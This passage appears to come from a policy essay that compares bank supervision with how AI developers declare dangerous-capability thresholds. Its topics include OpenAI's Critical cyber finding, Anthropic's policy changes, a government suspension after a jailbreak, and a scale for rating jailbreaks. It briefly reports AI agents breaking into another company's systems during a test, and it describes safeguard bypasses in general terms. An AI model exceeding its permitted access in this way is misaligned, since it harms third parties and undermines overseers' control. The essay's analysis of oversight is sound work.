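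Only 24 of the 445 observations in this test are in the yellow group, and a bank with an honest but poor model would also have exceptions quarter after quarter. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality is unlikely to change suddenly at the threshold, and they found no similar jump when they moved the threshold elsewhere. If they are right, severity had opposite effects at two points in the same system. The costly capital requirement triggered by an honest report encouraged banks to understate their risk. The threat of the yellow zone, which a bank enters when its losses exceed its reports, discouraged this as long as the bank could still avoid the zone.

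Weak banks might still have worse models for reasons unrelated to incentives. Comparing how different banks rate the same risk is one way to check. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, did this with syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to a borrower together. Within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates, and the difference was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. The result for opaque loans is worrying for AI, because a model's capabilities are usually harder to judge than a company's ability to repay a loan.

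In both studies, banks had little capital for various reasons, whereas in Portugal the requirement itself changed. In 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly raised the capital that some Portuguese banks had to hold, which Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2023) treated as a natural experiment in *When Losses Turn into Loans*. The affected banks cut their lending overall but moved credit towards struggling firms whose loan losses they had under-reported. New credit can keep a struggling borrower afloat, so the bank avoids declaring a loss that would further reduce its capital. Blattner and colleagues calculated that the resulting misuse of labour and other inputs accounted for about 22% of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012.

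In a 2017 draft, Blattner and colleagues said that the affected banks increased their under-reporting of losses. The abstract of the 2023 article instead describes the shift in lending, so the lending shift is the safer finding. It also shows that concealment can do damage beyond the missing information. A bank with a hidden bad loan has a reason to lend more to the same borrower, and an AI developer that has understated a danger may have a reason to keep the model in use, since withdrawing it would raise questions.

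### Strict supervisors and corrected accounts

Studies of American supervisors, by contrast, suggest that banks admit more losses when their supervisors are stricter. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans while a federal supervisor was in charge.

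*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) studied US commercial banks from 2001 to 2010. It measured how strict each state's regulator was by comparing its ratings with federal ratings of the same banks. Banks with strict regulators were more likely to restate their accounts, and the effect was strongest before economic downturns and among banks with riskier assets. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, the effect became statistically significant in 2007, at the first signs of the housing crisis. It was less pronounced after 2008, perhaps because even lax regulators were by then examining banks more closely.

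Correia and colleagues studied banks that happened to get a stricter supervisor just as the crisis began. These banks continued to receive closer attention because supervisors were later too busy to look hard at many new cases. They recognised more losses and paid lower dividends than other banks. Their chance of failing was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%, but regulators closed the failing ones about a year sooner and the deposit insurance fund lost less on them. The extra information about losses came with less lending, even in categories of loans with fairly low default rates.

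*Financial statements and reality*, a study of corrections to American banks' quarterly reports, found that banks with emerging problems often significantly under-reported them, "intentionally or not", and that examinations played a significant role in uncovering them. When a bank restates its accounts because an examiner found a bad loan, the public gets the information, but the bank may be no more honest than before. The evidence on strict supervisors therefore shows more clearly that examiners can extract information than that banks volunteer it.

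### Whether the chance of discovery explains the difference

The reporting condition can reconcile these results. Suppose the penalty for concealment is $150 million and a bank thinks a hidden loss has a 40% chance of being discovered. The bank will admit the loss if doing so costs no more than $100 million. If a new capital requirement raises that cost to $150 million, the bank will hide the loss. If inspectors then raise the chance of discovery to 50%, the bank will admit it again. A harsher requirement can therefore increase hiding while stricter inspection reduces it.

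Portugal comes closest to a direct test, because researchers have studied both a higher capital requirement and on-site inspections there. The higher capital requirement pushed credit towards struggling firms. Correia and colleagues cite work by Bonfim and colleagues (2023), who found that inspections made Portuguese banks less inclined to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because banks keep lending to them. They also cite an Italian study by Passalacqua and colleagues (2021), in which banks became more likely to reclassify loans as bad after unexpected examinations. Both results fit the idea that discovery matters, and the Portuguese one suggests that inspections change banks' lending as well as their reporting.

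However, strict supervisors also give lower ratings, take more enforcement action and close more banks, so severity rises along with the chance of discovery. In the American crisis data, strict supervision nearly doubled a bank's chance of failing, yet the banks still recognised more losses. The higher chance of discovery may have outweighed the harsher consequences, or examiners may have forced the banks to recognise them. None of these studies measures the chance of discovery separately. A cleaner test would vary how often examiners visit while keeping the consequences the same.

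Discovery still seems to me the best explanation, because a bank that cannot hide a loss has no choice about disclosing it, however severe the consequences. If so, a regulator that wants to impose severe restrictions on AI models needs inspectors who can see the evidence directly. Severe restrictions that rely on the developer's own report are more like the Portuguese capital requirement.

### Why AI reports are harder to check

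A bank can check a trading desk's forecast against actual results every day, and a bad loan usually becomes apparent within months, when the borrower stops paying. But a developer's claim that its model can't help someone build a weapon may go untested for years, and the first evidence that it is wrong could be a disaster. Bank data therefore probably overstate how quickly an AI regulator would discover that a developer had understated its risks.

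Bank examiners also work with settled methods. They can check a loan file to see whether the borrower has paid, and apply accounting rules that the bank's auditors accept. AI evaluators still disagree about how hard to test a model before concluding that it lacks a capability, and about what score counts as dangerous. A developer that reports a low result may therefore be reporting honestly. Even with 250 results a year and an agreed definition of an exception, the Basle Committee couldn't find a cut-off that reliably separated good bank risk models from bad ones.

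Inspection on this scale also requires a large staff. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve has more than 2,300. AI has no comparable group of inspectors, and to build one, regulators would have to compete with developers for the same specialists.

Two methods from the bank studies would be easier to copy. Several evaluators could test the same AI model independently, as several banks rate the same borrower, so that an unusually low estimate would stand out. Begley and colleagues also propose judging each bank's exceptions against the average for all banks in the same quarter. If users later discovered a capability that every developer had missed in testing, the tests would probably be at fault, but if only one developer had missed it, a regulator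 would have a good reason to ask for that developer's logs.

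## What AI developers have declared under their own safety frameworks

AI developers also have graded schedules, but they mostly wrote their own. These schedules consist of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays further work or release until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, illustrated it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment with a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would release it only if determined users reliably failed to get this help, and store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause when it saw the capability coming.

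Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, and eight of the policies included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Developers mostly apply these policies themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

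### Declared thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a milder and a more severe tier for the same danger. A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's policy linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of protections. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, with early-warning marks below them.

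The table lists the main declarations, along with two cases in which a company judged that a model had not reached the level.

| Date | Developer and threshold | Company's judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: helping people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low | ASL-3 protections, including filters and tighter security |
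| July 2025 | OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry (ChatGPT agent) | Treated as High, as a precaution | High-standard safeguards before release |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind: help with such weapons (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Early-warning mark reached, but not the critical level | More testing and safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: High in cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
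| June 2026 | Anthropic: CB-2, help with novel chemical or biological weapons (Claude Mythos 5) | Not crossed | ASL-3 protections continue |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra) | "Cannot rule out" | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical-standard safeguards |
| 1 September 2026 | The same | Threshold met | The same |

After every declaration before August 2026, the developer could still release its model once it had added safeguards. But safeguards have drawbacks for developers too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

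The companies also declared these thresholds on fairly weak evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic acted because it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. A company can justify installing filters on such evidence, but stopping work for a year would be much harder to justify.

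Anthropic now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). CB-1 calls for the ASL-3 protections that the company already has. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Outsiders can't easily tell how close that judgement was.

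Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have declared that a model has reached a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's High level would apply if a model helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant would. The only consequence is High-standard security, which OpenAI's framework already requires for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity. Declaring this level would add little to OpenAI's obligations, so fear of the restriction is a poor explanation for why it hasn't done so.

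In February 2026, Anthropic replaced two of its AI research thresholds with a single one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). The lower of the two had applied to any model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model met it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold applies to a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic later said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. That may or may not have met the old lower threshold, but Anthropic no longer has to determine whether it did.

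### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out either capability for its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

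Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had stopped, but some training and testing that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

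The August measures were partly a response to the Critical finding and partly a response to harm that OpenAI could not have hidden. OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The incident involved a different model, and Hugging Face already knew about it.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, though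 OpenAI had added further filtering and monitoring.

The general release began on 3 September. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The most severe threshold in the framework thus led to a delay of several weeks and a limited release. By the time OpenAI formally declared that the threshold had been reached, the largest training run had resumed and only some smaller experimental runs were still paused.

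Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule depends on when the halt was supposed to start. If it applied from 1 September, OpenAI already had safeguards it considered adequate. If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger it on 7 August, OpenAI halted only partly, because some Astra training continued. Taken literally, the rule would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, although the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI decides what is sufficient in both cases.

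The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had a firmer test, which allowed the company to develop a model further only if the model scored High or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI replaced this wording in April 2025, well before it rated any model Critical, so the change is weak evidence that the company was trying to avoid a threshold it was about to reach.

By 18 August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the existing definition when it declared Astra Critical two weeks later. In the meantime, it had tightened some of its working rules by requiring more monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

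OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training again. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company complained that it had made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

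### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause, even though the policy stated that Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

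Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but turned stronger measures, such as security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would adopt them only if other companies did too or if it had a clear lead. In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some used only inside the company. It also promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "no hard commitments".

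Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, it would lose its place at the frontier and, with it, the ability to do useful safety research. Its announcement also described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. More powerful models were available before slower studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety.

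Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy but was giving his own views, argued that a hard pause requirement distorts risk assessment. He was worried about the thresholds for giving substantial help to state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing or nearly pausing, potentially for years.

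Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little public benefit. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He expected Risk Reports to be more honest because their conclusions would not trigger excessive self-imposed consequences.

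In terms of the reporting condition, Karnofsky thought c was very large and D, the harm a declaration would prevent, was small. He expected rivals close behind to see a pause as an opportunity. He also thought Anthropic would look as if it was raising a false alarm if its evidence was too weak to prove a high risk.

Karnofsky was defending the change, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure, although it was also awkward for an employee to admit. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements. His account is therefore good evidence that people inside a developer feel the incentive, but it doesn't show that the incentive changed a result.

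Karnofsky had a more favourable view of ASL-3. One goal was to stop users from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the level of protection it did without something like the policy, because many teams had to cooperate and the policy made the goal a shared priority. At least on paper, Anthropic would also have had to pause if it failed to meet this requirement, but it could meet it. This fits the earlier analysis of escalation, in which the threat of a later halt deters developers mainly from reporting dangers they don't know how to fix.

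Williams and Freund thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company took a danger seriously, and might have led governments or rivals to act. They did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but still justified deployment. They also feared that other developers would weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in exchange.

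They became more positive after looking more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and using the escape clause instead would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances.

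If Karnofsky is right, version 3.0 should produce franker findings, but those findings will have fewer consequences. The public gains only if somebody else acts on the reports or if embarrassment makes Anthropic add safeguards. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that embarrassment will have this effect, and says the old policy also worked mainly through publicly declared goals that leaders supported.

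### A second framework for California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, alleged that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and that it had no binding provisions on internal deployments. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, published the exchange that followed. According to his summary, Amodei defended both this framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

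In a later post, Mowshowitz drew the harsher conclusion that Anthropic had shown it would make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He worried that any developer could do the same with the risk assessments that new laws might require.

Though the compliance framework is weaker in some ways, Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, which version 3.0 of the main policy dropped. The company also says that much of the framework reflects practices it has developed since 2023. Calvin's objection about internal use is more serious, because a model can be stolen or cause an accident before release, which an early halt is meant to prevent.

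OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and Europe, while the company's practices that go beyond the law stay in the original framework. Developers have a reason to keep the two separate, because a company will be careful about promising a halt in a document that the law obliges it to follow. A law that enforces developers' own frameworks may therefore lead them to write milder ones.

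### Do developers avoid the severe thresholds?

At first, the record seems to strongly support the idea that developers declare when they reach thresholds with mild consequences but avoid or rewrite those with severe ones. Developers declared reaching several thresholds that required only safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before declaring that it had reached any threshold likely to trigger a pause, and OpenAI formally confirmed its Critical rating only after restarting its largest run.

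Another explanation is that models reached the lower thresholds first. Developers attach the most severe restrictions to the greatest dangers, so even an honest company would declare the thresholds with milder restrictions earlier. Suppose a model line reaches High today and Critical in twelve months. An honest developer would declare Critical in month 12 and an evasive one in month 18, so their records would be identical until month 12.

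Some of the evidence favours this explanation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding extremely high. About sixteen months later, OpenAI declared that Astra had met it. By its own account, OpenAI had disclosed this possibility within a day of concluding that it could not rule it out. Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 also came after the company had removed the pause, so fear of triggering a pause can't explain why it said that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. A declaration might still have hurt Anthropic's reputation or led to government action, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 that year.

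Astra isn't a clean test either. OpenAI made its August disclosure while people were already investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It probably expected a concealed finding to come out, and the reporting condition predicts that a developer will disclose even a severe finding when discovery is likely enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

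Developers can also remove a threshold before anyone knows whether a model is close to it. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, and Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its usage rules. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its view, but its framework can no longer produce a Critical finding on persuasion.

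Developers sometimes accept restrictions that require large sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead. Anthropic's main policy did not require this delay, since version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations that February. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases suggest that developers will make large sacrifices when they choose the restriction and decide when it ends, but are much less willing to commit in advance to a halt of unknown length.

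A company could also treat the thresholds differently without hiding anything, because it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence before stopping development than before adding a filter. From outside, this would look much like avoidance, since developers would declare mild thresholds on suspicion and severe ones only on proof. The difference is whether the company tells the public about a doubtful result. OpenAI published its doubt about Astra on 7 August, before it had settled the question.

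Independent ratings of the same models would help most to show whether developers are avoiding severe ratings or their models are still far from the severe thresholds. If developers agree with outside evaluators about mild thresholds but give lower ratings near severe ones, avoidance becomes more likely. Similar evidence of avoidance came from weakly capitalised banks, which rated shared loans as safer than other lenders did. If both groups rate the models as far from the severe thresholds, the developers' ratings are probably accurate. The evaluators would need full access to the model and no stake in the result.

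Dated test records would show how long each developer took to get from a first worrying result to a declaration, and whether it took longer when the declaration could trigger a halt. The records should include how hard the testers tried and who could change the conclusion. For each threshold a developer rewrote, researchers would also need its best model's score on the day it began discussing the change. If developers repeatedly rewrote thresholds just as scores approached the severe levels, the pattern would be hard to explain by capability alone.

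To study the effect of Version 3.0, an outside group could retest Anthropic's models from before and after February 2026 against the old and new definitions, then compare the results with what the company said at the time. If Anthropic became more willing to acknowledge the same level of capability once the pause no longer applied, Karnofsky's "distortive pressures" had probably affected its judgements. The comparison would involve only a few models, and the company's attitude to risk may have changed for other reasons.

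A common measure of capability would make this easier. OpenAI has proposed basing thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

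## What followed when AI dangers became known to governments in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen most of the restrictions they faced and could decide when to lift them. In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction on Anthropic about a day after learning of a weakness in the company's newest public model. Amazon had found the weakness, so the case is mainly evidence about outsiders who find weaknesses and about developers that share their models for testing. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Those cases are more direct evidence about what developers do with their own findings.

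### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for finding and repairing software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

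| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the White House and the Treasury Secretary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
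| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls after Anthropic adds safeguards |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The finding reached the government partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative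 or at the White House's request.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

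The restriction was formally milder than a halt. The letter required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by shutting everyone out. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

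Ayres and Braithwaite expected an agency whose only power is drastic to use it hardly ever. The administration first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, but it imposed the controls, a drastic measure, only hours later. Anthropic therefore had almost no time to fix the problem first.

For much of the suspension, it was also unclear what would end it. Officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, but many experts think this is impossible for any current model. A developer that took this condition literally would have expected a very long halt, but the controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, and some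 users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

In that commentary, the education company DeepLearning.AI doubted that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argued that any intervention should follow a predictable process. The company disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. A developer deciding whether to report a finding would also want to know whether to expect an 18-day suspension and a new filter or the indefinite loss of its best model, and one case gives it little basis for predicting which.

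### How serious the finding was

Anthropic called the bypass narrow from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a small number of minor, already known flaws. It argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

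Officials were at least as troubled by Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, an administration adviser, called the issue serious but said it should be easy to resolve.

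Another official said that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This may explain why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models failed to persuade the government. Even if the flaws in Amazon's report were trivial, officials may have worried that someone who bypassed one safeguard might bypass others and reach abilities no weaker model has. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

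Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents, because the model had done what defenders need it to do. She and other security experts then signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

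Anthropic was losing business while it made its case, and the security experts had lost a tool they valued. The closest thing to an independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing unit. Its researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The unit belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to downplay the problem, but this account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

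The harsh response probably had other causes besides the finding. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had angered security officials by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

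The government might have asked a company it was on better terms with to fix the problem within a few weeks. If so, the severity of the restrictions a developer should expect depends partly on its relations with officials, and a published schedule of restrictions wouldn't reveal that. The case therefore can't show how the government would treat the same finding about another company's model.

### What the case means for outside finders

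Anthropic had little opportunity to conceal the finding, because Amazon had it first and Jassy told the White House two days after the model's release. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have reported the bypass on its own.

Amazon reported a finding that hurt its own interests, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offered Claude models through its cloud service. But no government had suspended a frontier model before, so Jassy could not have known how much his call would hurt Amazon, and Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls. One Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The next company that finds a bypass will know that reporting it can get a model taken offline.

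Outside finders also have different incentives. A security researcher who uses the model every day would lose access if the government reacted harshly, and so has a reason to tell only the developer. A rival gains customers from a halt, and so has a reason to tell the government first and perhaps to exaggerate. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials, so their interests are unclear. A shutdown based on outsiders' reports therefore raises the same worry about false alarms as coordinated pausing does.

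The severity of restrictions can also affect whether a developer allows outside testing. Suppose early testing by an outside company is worth $20 million to a developer because the developer can fix the weaknesses the testers find. If there is a 5% chance that a finding reaches the government and triggers a halt costing $1 billion, the developer expects to lose $50 million by letting the testers in, so it has a reason to keep them out. If the finding would trigger only $50 million of safeguards, the expected loss is $2.5 million, far less than the testing is worth.

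Refusing access to testers protects a developer less once its model is on sale. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, when other customers could have done the same. Developers are therefore most tempted to refuse access when outsiders can't otherwise use the model, as with a restricted model like Mythos 5 or one that only the developer's staff can use.

Anthropic responded by setting up a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. A developer may prefer to hear about a bypass before release, when fixing it would cause a delay rather than a recall. But Anthropic made these commitments when it had just regained permission to sell its best model, so they don't show what a developer would offer if it were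 free to choose.

### A severity scale for bypasses

The dispute over Amazon's report was hard to settle because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for rating flaws in programs. During the suspension, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

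In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators give a jailbreak four scores and add them up to find its level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, they stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

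In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar system. The table compares the two. Its details of the Forum's system come from *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware.

| What evaluators score | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | From 0 for no gain to 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | From 0 for no gain to 3 for attacks like those of a model without safeguards |
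| Range of tasks | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if experts must steer the model; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

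Both versions measure gain relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have scored high for gain, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would also have scored zero for gain and been rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. Anthropic began drafting the scale after the government had suspended its model over that finding.

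Anthropic's draft contains a partial safeguard against understatement. The total score sets a minimum level, which evaluators can raise, for instance if a bypass has no quick repair, but cannot lower. A developer that scored its own bypasses could still choose low scores. The score for gain matters most, and it depends on what other models can do, which the developer may have to judge from its own tests.

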